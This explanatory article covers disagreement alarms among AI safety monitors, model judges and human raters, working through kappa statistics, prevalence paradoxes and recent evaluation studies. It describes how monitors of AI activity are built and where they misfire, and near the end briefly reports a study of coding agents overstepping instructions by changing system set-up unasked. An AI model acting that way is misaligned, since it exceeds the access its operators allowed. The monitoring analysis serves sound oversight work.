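# Disagreement alarms in AI safety: allowing for the disagreement to be expected among models, monitors and raters

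## What is a disagreement alarm, and why does it sound when nothing is wrong?

A disagreement alarm is a rule that flags a case, or a whole system, because raters gave different labels. A rater here is any person, model or monitor that labels a case, for instance as harmful or benign. A monitor is a program, now usually a language model, that checks another AI system's outputs or actions for problems. The usual response is escalation, which means sending the case to a more expensive or more authoritative reviewer.

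Disagreement alarms are attractive because AI systems produce far more than people can read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses figures published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them. Checking where two cheap raters disagree seems a sensible way to choose which transcripts people should read, but competent raters often disagree on ordinary cases, and an alarm that doesn't allow for this will mostly pick up ordinary disagreement.

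### Three alarms in use

Panels of model judges are one common setting for disagreement alarms. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied why AI coding agents submit wrong engineering code after their own tests have passed. Three models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) independently read 249 failed attempts and picked every label that applied from a list of checking failures. If all three chose the same set of labels, those labels stood. Any difference sent the case to a fourth model, GPT-6 Astra, which was told not to decide by majority vote. The alarm went off in 145 of the 249 cases, or 58%.

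This can happen even when the judges mostly agree, because the rule requires all three to agree on all six main types of failure. If they all agreed on each type nine times in ten, and disagreements on different types were independent, 47% of cases would still trip the alarm. AI safety work uses the same arrangement. For *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, a human adjudicator settled the cases on which two AI safety evaluators disagreed.

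A person can also check a monitor directly. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta does this for AI agents that talk to businesses' customers. A model judge and a human reviewer label the same conversation, and the human does not see the model's label. If they agree, that label is final. Otherwise, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning.

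Both raters can also be people. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to harmful requests, two annotators labelled 185 responses. They agreed on 183 of them about whether the model had refused. Both gave a definite answer about whether the response was unsafe in 183 cases, and they agreed in 182 of those. Adjudication settled the few labels that remained open.

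The alarm sounds on about 1% of cases in one study and 58% in another, but neither figure alone shows whether a rater is good or bad. The rate also depends on the task, the rule for what counts as a difference, and the number of raters. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software design, shows the effect of adding raters. Nine model judgments of each item agreed 94.1% of the time when compared in pairs, but all nine agreed on only 85.8% of items. Two human reviewers on the same benchmark agreed on 89.6% of 852 judgments, so an alarm on their disagreements would have sounded about once in every ten judgments.

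### Where ordinary disagreement comes from

Some of it is random error near the decision boundary, the point at which a rater's verdict tips from one label to the other. The cleanest demonstration uses a single rater. For *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), the experimenters had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the same 50 pairs of AI answers ten times over, with identical inputs and the setting that controls randomness at zero. On 40 of the 50 pairs, all ten verdicts matched. On the other ten, which the paper treats as close calls, any two runs clashed about a third of the time. That works out at 6.4% over all the items. Two copies of this judge, with nothing whatever to distinguish them, would set off a disagreement alarm on about one item in sixteen. (The judge was picking the better of two answers, not labelling harm, so the figure for a safety monitor could be quite different.)

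Raters can also see the cases in much the same way but differ in how strictly they score them. Educational testing has long treated strictness as a property of the rater, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied that field's methods to twelve models grading 977 Portuguese-language practice essays. The models tracked human scores about equally well, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and the most generous were 219 points apart on a scale of 1,000. On a set of English essays, the models' spread covered 15–33% of the score range, while two trained humans differed by about 1%. That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the gap between the extremes of eleven raters tends to exceed the gap between two. On a matched measure of spread, the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters.

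Automated safety judges can also be stricter or more lenient than human annotators. The judge in *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) was stricter. Human annotators who checked its labels relabelled as safe 11.33% of the responses it had called unsafe, but disputed only 1.67% of those it had passed. The judge in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) was more lenient. It differed from the human labels on 14 of 200 responses, and it had passed 13 of those 14 when the humans had called them unsafe.

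A difference in strictness should produce this one-sidedness. If two raters ranked every case identically and differed only in where they drew the line, then in every disagreement the strict rater would flag the case and the lenient one would pass it. Different flag rates also set a minimum number of disagreements. If one monitor flags 8% of cases and another flags 3%, they must disagree on at least 5%, however well both rank cases by how bad they are.

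Changing how strict a judge is will more often change its verdicts on items near the boundary between safe and unsafe. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four model judges with a more lenient version of their instructions. Nearly all the verdicts that changed went from unsafe to safe, and verdicts changed more often on ambiguous items than on clear ones. For Gemini Flash, the rates were 50% and 30%. Even 30% is high for clear items, so a change of threshold can affect many cases that are not borderline.

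Raters may also disagree because they hold different values or read the rule differently. They then don't share one ranking of the items on which each could set a threshold. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) compares commercial services that tell advertisers which news pages are "unsafe" for their brands. Two of the services, Oracle and IAS, disagreed on 29.8% of the 329 articles that only those two had rated. IAS was the strictest of the three services in the study overall and Oracle the most lenient, which would explain many of the articles that IAS flagged and Oracle passed. But Oracle also flagged 21 articles that IAS passed, which a difference in tolerance can't explain, though random error may explain a few.

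We can sometimes see how human raters' readings differed. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied 350 conversations with AI models, each labelled by 123 people. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the instructions asked only about the model's reply. Others judged only the reply, as instructed, but thought that changing the subject was not an adequate response to a harmful remark, a point the rule left open. Some disagreements were between groups. When a user argued that the Earth was flat and the model replied kindly and moved on to Mount Everest, Millennial raters tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Experts disagree too, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement among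 experts rating mental-health AI to the different frameworks and norms they bring to the task.

### The two-monitor example

A worked example can show how much disagreement two decent monitors should produce. It uses three more terms. Prevalence is the share of cases that are truly harmful. Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that a rater flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign cases that a rater flags.

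Take 200,000 cases with a prevalence of 1%, so that 2,000 are harmful and 198,000 benign. Two monitors read all of them. Each has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and their errors are independent given the truth. This last condition means that, once it is settled whether a case is harmful, one monitor's label gives no further clue to the other's. (Real monitors often make the same mistakes, which changes the numbers considerably and calls for separate treatment.)

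On a harmful case, both monitors flag with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both miss with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. That leaves 0.18 for a split. On a benign case, both flag with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and neither flags with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, which leaves 0.095 for a split. Multiplying by the numbers of harmful and benign cases gives the expected counts:

| | Harmful | Benign | All cases | Share harmful |
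|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both monitors flag | 1,620 | 495 | 2,115 | 76.6% |
| Exactly one flags | 360 | 18,810 | 19,170 | 1.9% |
| Neither flags | 20 | 178,695 | 178,715 | 0.01% |
| Total | 2,000 | 198,000 | 200,000 | 1.0% |

The monitors disagree on 19,170 cases, 9.6% of the total, and fewer than 2% of these disagreements involve harmful cases. Independent errors at modest rates are enough to cause this, even though neither monitor is faulty or stricter than the other and both read the rule the same way. Their 90.4% agreement is slightly higher than that of the two human reviewers in *SLR-Eval*, so it isn't unusually low. Some of that agreement would occur even if the monitors' labels were unrelated to the cases.

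Most disagreements occur on benign cases because there are 99 benign cases for every harmful one. The monitors are more likely to split on a harmful case (18%) than on a benign one (9.5%), so a disagreement is some evidence of harm, but it raises the probability only from 1% to 1.9%. If both monitors flag a case, the probability rises to 76.6%.

People at Anthropic read 50 cases a week. At that rate, reading all 19,170 splits would take more than seven years and find 360 harmful cases.

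One might object that a 5% false-alarm rate is far too high for a serious monitor. The share of all cases that a rater flags, rightly or wrongly, is its flag rate, and it follows from the other three quantities. In the form that Luo and Gao give:

flag rate = false-alarm rate + (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × prevalence

Each monitor in the example flags 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.01, or 5.85%, of cases, dozens of times the one or two flags per thousand that Pistillo and colleagues report. Suppose instead that the false-alarm rate is 0.1% and one case in 10,000 is harmful, with sensitivity still at 90%. Each monitor then flags about one case in a thousand, a realistic rate. Disagreements fall to about 0.2% of cases, but the share of them that are harmful also falls, to 0.9%, because harm is rarer too.

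### An alarm about a case and an alarm about a rate

The alarms described so far each flag a single case. Another type can use the same raters, but it tracks how often they disagree across many cases and sounds when that rate changes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for AI scribes, programs that draft doctors' notes. A model judge's verdict on one note can send that note to a clinician, while its verdicts on many notes describe how well the scribe is working.

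Noise can make single outcomes unreliable while barely changing the overall score. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of single outcomes changed when the judge ran again with nothing altered, but the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled. The two models were close to evenly matched, so there may have been more close calls than usual.

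The two alarms therefore need different corrections. A case alarm needs to account for how readily competent raters would split on a similar case, and how likely harm is when they do. A rate alarm needs a figure for expected disagreement, which is the disagreement that raters working normally would produce on the whole batch, plus an allowance for variation between batches. In the two-monitor example, the expected rate is 9.6%, so a week at that rate is not unusual, even though it contains 19,170 splits.

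Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that a rise in disagreement between judge and clinicians may come from a change in the judge, in the system under review, or in the cases coming in. A change in the judge is plausible, since all five of the model version changes that Sunkavalli tested made grading stricter or more lenient.

In the two-monitor example, a small change to one monitor adds more splits than a doubling of harmful cases. If an update makes one monitor slightly stricter and raises its false-alarm rate from 5% to 6%, the expected number of splits rises from 19,170 to 20,952. If both monitors stay the same and the number of harmful cases doubles from 2,000 to 4,000, with the total still at 200,000, the expected number of splits rises by only 170, to 19,340.

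## How do Cohen's and Fleiss's kappa calculate the agreement expected by chance?

The two monitors' 90.4% agreement includes some chance agreement, meaning agreement that would occur even if the raters' labels had nothing to do with the cases. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, and Fleiss's kappa, for a panel, are statistics that correct for it. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

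### Why percentage agreement was thought inadequate

Percentage agreement depends on the number of labels. Two raters who choose at random between two equally likely labels agree half the time, and with three labels they agree a third of the time. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, trace this objection to percentage agreement to the psychologist William Scott, who raised it in 1955. Agreement also rises when one label is much more common than the other. If two raters each give the more common label to a random 95% of cases, they agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²), so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

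*Cohen's Kappa*, a set of teaching notes from the University of York, gives a small example in which observer A answers "yes" for 20 of 100 subjects. Observer B also answers "yes" for 20 and agrees with A on 80 subjects. Observer C answers "no" every time and also agrees with A on 80. Percentage agreement therefore can't distinguish an observer who looks at the subjects from one who doesn't.

The problem is worse for safety monitors because they flag so few cases. In the two-monitor example, the monitors agree with each other on 90.4% of cases, but a monitor that never flagged anything would agree with either of them on 94.15%.

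### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen proposed his correction in 1960. It starts from a table of how often each combination of labels occurred. For the two monitors, the expected counts are:

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 2,115 | 9,585 | 11,700 |
| A does not flag | 9,585 | 178,715 | 188,300 |
| Total | 11,700 | 188,300 | 200,000 |

Observed agreement, written Po, is the share of cases on which the labels match: (2,115 + 178,715) / 200,000 = 0.904.

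For chance agreement, written Pe, Cohen kept each rater's own flag rate and supposed that the flags fell on cases at random. Each monitor flags 11,700 cases, or 5.85%. Both would flag the same case with probability 0.0585 × 0.0585 = 0.003, and neither would flag it with probability 0.9415 × 0.9415 = 0.886. Adding the two gives a chance agreement of 0.890, or 89.0%. In general, if the flag rates are a and b:

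Pe = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Two monitors that flagged cases at random would thus agree 89.0% of the time, which leaves 11.0 percentage points for real monitors to gain. These two gained 1.4 of them. Kappa is the share gained:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = 0.0143 / 0.1102 = 0.13

The same calculation gives different kappas for two pairs of York observers. A and B would agree on 68% of subjects by chance, so their observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa of 0.375. A and C also agree on 80%, but their expected agreement by chance is 80% too, since C always answers "no" and A does so 80% of the time, so their kappa is 0.

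For a disagreement alarm, it helps to turn the formula round, as *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* does:

kappa = 1 − observed disagreement / chance disagreement

If the two monitors flagged cases at random at these rates, we would expect them to disagree on 22,031 cases. They disagreed on 19,170, which is 13% fewer, so kappa is 0.13. Kappa is very low, even though each monitor catches 90% of harmful cases, mainly because harm is rare.

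### Scott's pi and pooled flag rates

Scott had already proposed a coefficient of his own, pi, in 1955. It uses the same ratio as kappa, but it calculates chance agreement from a single flag rate, the average of the two raters' rates. If that average is m:

Pe = m² + (1 − m)²

When both raters flag equally often, as in the two-monitor example, pi and kappa are identical. Otherwise pi is lower, because pooling the rates raises the agreement expected by chance by half the square of the difference between them. The effect is usually small. If one monitor flags 8% of cases and another flags 3%, all of which the first also flags, kappa is 0.525 and pi is 0.519.

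The choice matters more when the flag rates differ more. Observers A and C answered "yes" for 20% and 0% of subjects, an average of 10%. Two raters who each answered "yes" at random 10% of the time would agree on 82% of subjects. A and C agreed on only 80%, so their pi is −0.11. Their kappa is 0.

Some statisticians object that, for a given observed agreement, Cohen's kappa is higher when the raters' flag rates differ more. Artstein and Poesio think this objection is overstated, because observed and chance agreement come from the same labels and don't vary independently. In their view, the choice between Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi should depend on what "chance" means. Kappa estimates chance agreement between the two particular raters who produced the labels, and pi estimates it between any two raters from the same pool. That would make kappa the natural choice for two fixed monitors, and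 pi for cases that go to whichever reviewers are free.

### Fleiss's kappa for a panel

Three or more raters can partly agree on a case. In 1971 the biostatistician Joseph Fleiss measured this partial agreement by counting pairs. The agreement score for a case is the number of pairs of raters who gave the same label, divided by the total number of pairs.

Five judges form ten pairs. If they are unanimous, all ten pairs agree and the case scores 1. If they split four to one, the four judges in the majority form six agreeing pairs, and the score is 0.6. A three-to-two split gives three agreeing pairs on one side and one on the other, so the score is 0.4. With two labels, no case can score lower than that, because at least three of the five judges must choose the same label.

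The average score over all cases is the observed agreement. Chance agreement comes from the pooled flag rate, exactly as in Scott's pi, and the final ratio is the same as before. Suppose five judges label 100 cases:

| Votes to flag | Cases | Score per case | Flags given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 80 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 of 5 | 10 | 0.6 | 10 |
| 2 of 5 | 5 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 25 |

The average score is (85 × 1 + 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.4) / 100 = 0.93. The judges gave 45 flags out of a possible 500, a pooled flag rate of 9%, so chance agreement is 0.09² + 0.91² = 0.836. Fleiss's kappa is (0.93 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or 0.57.

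An alarm that sounds whenever the panel is not unanimous would sound on 15 of these cases, although pairs of judges disagree on only 7% of them on average. Fleiss's kappa depends on this pairwise disagreement rate, so it doesn't directly show how often such an alarm will sound.

Fleiss's kappa requires the same number of ratings for every case, but the ratings can come from different people. Judges 1 to 5 could rate one case and judges 6 to 10 the next. The calculation uses only the number of votes for each label, so it treats the raters as interchangeable. This suits a large group of annotators who divide the work.

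Fleiss's kappa fits less well when the same few models judge everything. If one model is much stricter than the rest, the vote counts don't show which one, and pooling hides its flag rate. Artstein and Poesio point out that the name "kappa" has caused confusion, because Fleiss's coefficient extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. In 1982, Davies and Fleiss published an extension of Cohen's kappa that keeps each rater's flag rate separate.

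### The gap between agreement and kappa in 21 model judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared raw agreement with kappa. They tested 21 models from nine providers as judges on three benchmarks, in 118 runs that produced about 541,000 judgments. In some runs, they compared the judges' verdicts with the benchmark's labels. In others, they repeated the same judgments or swapped the order of the two answers to see whether a judge's verdict changed.

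The widest gaps were on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons in which human experts had picked the better of two AI answers or called a tie. The judges matched the human verdicts 79% to 85% of the time (their exact match), but their kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with an exact match of 84.9%. Multiplying each judge's kappa by 100 and subtracting it from exact match gives gaps of 33.8 to 41.3 points.

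It is only arithmetic that every judge has a gap. When both figures describe the same cases, the formula for kappa implies:

Po − kappa = (1 − Po) × Pe / (1 − Pe)

The right-hand side is above zero whenever agreement is imperfect and chance agreement is above zero. The subtraction also mixes two kinds of quantity, since exact match is a share of cases and kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that was achieved.

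On RewardBench, another of the benchmarks, this arithmetic explains nearly all of the gap. There are two labels, and Norman and colleagues shuffled the answers so that the better one was equally likely to come first or second. Chance agreement is therefore about one half, and the gap should equal the share of wrong verdicts. GPT-5.4 had an exact match of 94.0%, which implies a kappa of 0.88, close to the reported 0.879.

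The MT-Bench gap is too large to explain in this way. The paper puts chance agreement there at about one third, for three equally common labels, and says that exact match of 80–85% then corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. But with chance agreement of one third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. To bring it down to 0.48, chance agreement would have to be 71%. (The paper also says that balanced labels raise chance agreement, when in fact they lower it.)

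Ties probably account for much of the difference. Exact match leaves out every comparison that the human experts called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 means that the judge matched the humans on about 65% of all comparisons. About 20 of the 37 points between 85% and 0.48 would then come from counting different cases, and about 17 from the correction for chance.

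The gap between raw agreement and kappa shows that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench makes a judge look better than it is, but the gap is poor evidence about a particular judge's quality because it depends so heavily on the benchmark. It averaged 38.6 points on MT-Bench, about 24 on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers, and about 10 on RewardBench. Kappa also varied a great deal between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench.

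RewardBench's standard set-up always puts the better answer first, so the correct label never varies. As with observer C, the observed agreement then equals the agreement expected by chance, and kappa is 0 for every judge, however accurate. Norman and colleagues shuffled the answers to avoid this.

High agreement also doesn't mean that the verdicts are right. When Qwen 3 8B judged the same MT-Bench items repeatedly, its verdicts had a Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient closely related to Fleiss's kappa, of 0.992. Yet swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of items.

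### What counts as a high kappa

Papers often translate kappa into words, using a scale that Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, introduced:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| Below 0 | Poor |

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists classified patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43% of the 149 patients from Winnipeg, and their kappa works out at 0.208, which falls in the gap between "slight" and "fair".

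The labels for kappa values vary between writers. According to the University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, the statistician Douglas Altman kept Landis and Koch's cut-offs above zero but called the lowest band "poor" and the top two "good" and "very good". The kappa of 0.13 in the two-monitor example is "slight" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale and "poor" on Altman's. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of model judges in medicine, found ten studies with kappas from 0.59 to 0.88 and described the range as "moderate" to "strong", although 0.88 is "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale.

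A single label for overall kappa can also cover uneven agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested whether model judges could assess how safely AI models respond to users showing signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, which the paper calls "substantial". On individual criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 ("fair"), for whether a response embellished, to 0.97, for whether it failed to refer the user to help.

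According to the University of York notes, how large kappa should be depends on what the ratings are for. One alternative to fixed labels for kappa values is to compare a judge with people doing the same task. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five experts label the same items and compares each model judge's kappa with the range of the ten kappas between pairs of experts. This allows for a hard or ambiguous task, since the experts would find it hard too, but it can't show whether the experts were right.

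### Raters do not guess at random

John Uebersax objected to the idea of chance agreement itself. Pe is the agreement expected if every rater labelled every case at random, so a kappa clearly above 0 is evidence that they didn't. But Uebersax (1987) argued in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement* that once we know the raters weren't guessing, it is unclear what the size of kappa means.

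Uebersax showed that kappa depends on how raters make their decisions as well as on how accurate they are. Suppose that half of all patients have a disorder, and that every doctor correctly diagnoses the 80% of patients who are clear-cut cases and guesses on the other 20%. The doctors' kappa is 0.80. If instead no patient is clear-cut, and each doctor independently has an 80% chance of being right about each patient, kappa falls to 0.36. Uebersax warned that a researcher who relied on Landis and Koch's labels might reject a useful diagnostic procedure because its kappa was this low.

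The comparison is somewhat unfair to the second group of doctors, because lucky guesses raise the first group's accuracy to 90%. But even if the second group were also right 90% of the time, its kappa would be only 0.64. The first group agrees more because its doctors make all their mistakes on the same hard patients, so two of them will often make the same mistake.

Uebersax's objection matters for disagreement alarms because chance disagreement is the wrong baseline for them. In the two-monitor example, chance disagreement is 11.0% of cases, while working monitors are expected to disagree on 9.6%. If an alarm sounded only above the chance level, it would stay silent while disagreement rose from 9.6% to 11.0%. With the same flag rates and errors still independent given the truth, disagreement would reach 11.0% only when at least one monitor had lost all ability to tell harmful cases from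 benign ones.

Kappa also does not allow separately for a rater's ordinary inconsistency. In the tests for *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, some verdicts would have changed on a second run even under the old instructions, and kappa counts those changes along with the ones the new instructions caused. GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts changed least after the experimenters subtracted this background rate, but its kappa was only moderate. The paper therefore uses the rate of changed verdicts above the background rate as its main measure and reports kappa only in the supplementary data.

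## Why can kappa be low when raters almost always agree?

The two monitors in the running example agree on 90.4% of cases, yet their kappa is only 0.13. This is an example of the prevalence paradox, in which kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is much more common than the other. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described it in the 1990 paper *High Agreement but Low Kappa*. They also described the bias paradox, in which kappa can be higher, for the same level of agreement, when the raters' flag rates differ more. The prevalence paradox matters far more for safety monitors because harm is rare.

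### The prevalence paradox

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, illustrate it with pairs of raters who each answer "yes" or "no" for 100 subjects:

| Both "yes" | Only A "yes" | Only B "yes" | Both "no" | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 78% | 0.32 |
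| 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In each of the top two rows, the raters disagree on 15 subjects. With balanced labels, agreement can exceed chance by up to 50 percentage points, and the raters exceed it by 35. When "yes" is the usual answer, agreement can exceed chance by only 22 points, and the raters exceed it by 7.

These two pairs of raters could be equally accurate. Suppose each rater is right about 92% of the time, whatever the true answer, and errors are independent. They would produce roughly the top row if half the subjects were truly "yes", and roughly the middle row if about 95% were. Kappa would fall from 0.70 to 0.32 only because more of the subjects were truly "yes".

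The raters in the bottom row agree most often but have the lowest kappa. Each answered "no" five times, but never about the same subject. If each had given five "no" answers at random, both would have answered "no" about the same subject 0.25 times on average, so their agreement is only slightly worse than chance. If two of their "no" answers had been about the same subject, kappa would have been 0.16.

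### The bias paradox

Two more of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables have 60% agreement. In one, the first rater answers "yes" for 60 subjects and the second for 70, and kappa is 0.13. In the other, the counts are 60 and 30, and kappa is 0.26. The second pair differ much more in how often they say "yes", which would normally count against them, but their kappa is twice as high.

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed in 1993 that researchers who publish a kappa should publish two more numbers with it. The prevalence index is the share of cases that both raters flag minus the share that neither flags. It is 0 when the two labels are equally common and approaches 1 or −1 when one label dominates. The bias index is the difference between the raters' flag rates. (The prevalence index depends on the raters' labels, not on the truth. In the two-monitor example it is −0.88, while the true prevalence is 1%.)

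With two raters and two labels, these indices determine chance agreement completely:

chance agreement = (1 + prevalence index² − bias index²) / 2

Both paradoxes follow from this. A prevalence index further from zero raises chance agreement, so the same observed agreement gives a lower kappa. A bias index further from zero lowers chance agreement, which raises kappa.

The rise from 0.13 to 0.26 exaggerates the bias paradox, because the prevalence index also moves closer to zero, from 0.3 to −0.1. That change alone would have raised kappa to 0.20. Another pair of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables isolates the effect of bias, because both have 60% agreement and a prevalence index of 0.2. Raising the bias index from 0 to 0.3 in these tables raises kappa from 0.17 to 0.24.

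The bias paradox has little effect on monitors that rarely flag anything. If one monitor flags 8% of cases and another flags 3%, the squared bias index is 0.0025 and the squared prevalence index is 0.79.

### The same monitors with more harm

We can see the prevalence paradox in the two-monitor example by changing only the share of the 200,000 cases that are harmful, from 1% to 30%.

| | 1% harmful | 30% harmful |
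|---|---|---|
| Flag rate of each monitor | 5.85% | 30.5% |
| Cases on which they disagree | 19,170 | 24,100 |
| Observed agreement | 90.4% | 88.0% |
| Chance agreement | 89.0% | 57.6% |
| Kappa | 0.13 | 0.72 |

On Landis and Koch's scale, the monitors go from "slight" to "substantial" agreement, although they now disagree more often. For two equally good monitors with independent errors, the general formula is:

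kappa = (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)² × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) / [flag rate × (1 − flag rate)]

In *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens (2015) interpret kappa as the share of the variation in labels that comes from real differences between the cases. When 1% of cases are harmful, the cases barely differ, and most of the variation in labels comes from false alarms. When 30% are harmful, most of the variation comes from real differences between harmful and harmless cases.

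This makes it risky to apply a kappa measured on one set of cases to another. Erdmann and colleagues discuss a study in which four physicians examined 24 patients for a particular chest sign and reached a kappa of 0.50. That would fit a sensitivity of 92%, a false-alarm rate of 7% and a prevalence of 10%. With the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, their kappa would be 0.10 in a population with a prevalence of 1%. A safety team faces the same problem if it measures kappa on a test set full of harmful requests and then deploys the monitors on ordinary traffic.

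Kappa is also a poor guide to whether raters catch rare harm. Erdmann and colleagues calculated how it responds to small changes when sensitivity is 95%, the false-alarm rate is 5% and prevalence is 1%. Kappa is 0.14 at those values. It rises by about 0.12 if prevalence goes up one percentage point, by about 0.03 if the false-alarm rate falls one point, and by only about 0.003 if sensitivity goes up one point.

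Kappa isn't always low when harm is rare, though. If both monitors in the running example cut their false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1%, kappa would be 0.81 at 1% prevalence. Kappa also depends on which cases the raters get wrong. Uebersax illustrated this with two imagined groups of doctors, and objected that critics of kappa's dependence on prevalence were relying on one very specific model of diagnosis.

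*The Meaning of Kappa* (Guggenmoos-Holzmann, 1996) studied raters who, like some of those doctors, are consistent on clear cases and guess on unclear ones. Suppose 90% of cases are clear, and raters all flag the same 1% of the clear cases and each flag a random 1% of the unclear ones. Kappa is then 0.90, exactly the share of clear cases, even though flags are rare. If each rater instead flags a random half of the unclear cases, kappa drops to 0.55, although the share of clear cases hasn't changed. The paper concluded that kappa measures the share of consistent ratings only if raters flag unclear cases at the same rate as clear ones, which they may not do.

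### Low kappas in three safety evaluations

The prevalence paradox has appeared in several recent AI safety evaluations. *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) used five model judges to sort 6,675 prompts from eight collections of malicious requests by whether each prompt asked for working code or only for knowledge. In four collections, the majority vote was "code" for more than 99% of prompts. One collection had only ten prompts, too few for a useful kappa.

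| Collection | Majority vote "code" | Average agreement between pairs of judges | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalwareBench | 100% | 98.9% | −0.01 |
| RMCBench | 100% | 97.5% | −0.01 |
| ASTRA | 99.9% | 92.5% | −0.02 |
| RedCode | 100% | 85.0% | −0.08 |
| Scam2Prompt | 71% | 90.1% | 0.77 |
| CySecBench | 39% | 83.9% | 0.66 |
| AdvBench | 24% | 96.3% | 0.91 |

The judges agreed about equally often on RedCode and CySecBench, but kappa was −0.08 for RedCode and 0.66 for CySecBench. Young and Moody call kappa uninformative for the four lopsided collections and use average agreement there instead. All four averages are above 0.80, which Young and Moody treat as strong agreement.

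That is too reassuring for anyone who plans to escalate disagreements. On RedCode, the five judges were unanimous on 100 of the 160 prompts and split four to one on the other 60. An alarm that sounds whenever the panel isn't unanimous would sound on 37.5% of prompts. Kappa is slightly negative because the dissenting votes overlapped less than they would by chance. If the 60 votes had fallen at random, about eight prompts would have received two or more, but none did. One judge who read the rule differently could produce this pattern by casting most of the dissenting votes.

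Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found the same pattern within a single judge. They translated 300 AI responses to prompts such as requests for financial advice into five other languages, then checked whether each of six judges gave the same verdict in every language. One judge, Command-A, gave matching safety verdicts 98.67% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha was 0.09. These figures imply that it used the rarer of the two labels only about 13 times in 1,800 verdicts.

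The same judge's verdicts on whether a response was a refusal matched 99.89% of the time, with an alpha of 0.00. A single odd verdict in 1,800 would produce these figures. GPT-4o-Mini's safety verdicts matched every time, but its alpha was undefined because the formula divides by zero when a judge uses only one label. On prompts about violence and similar harms, where the labels were more mixed, Command-A's safety verdicts matched less often (94.62%), but alpha rose to 0.37.

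Vishnubhotla and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Young and Moody's. In their view, a dominant label inflates raw agreement, so a team that relies on it alone will overestimate how consistent its judges are. They recommend reporting both raw agreement and alpha. Some of their low alphas also reflect disagreement that any measure would pick up. When the six judges assessed the safety of the English advice, pairs agreed only 73.77% of the time, and alpha was −0.04. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had called most of the responses unsafe.

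The third evaluation, *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI coding agents overstep their instructions, for example by changing the computer's set-up without being asked. Three human annotators and three model judges labelled the same 200 runs for four kinds of misbehaviour. Eight of the twelve kappas between a judge and the annotators' majority vote were below zero.

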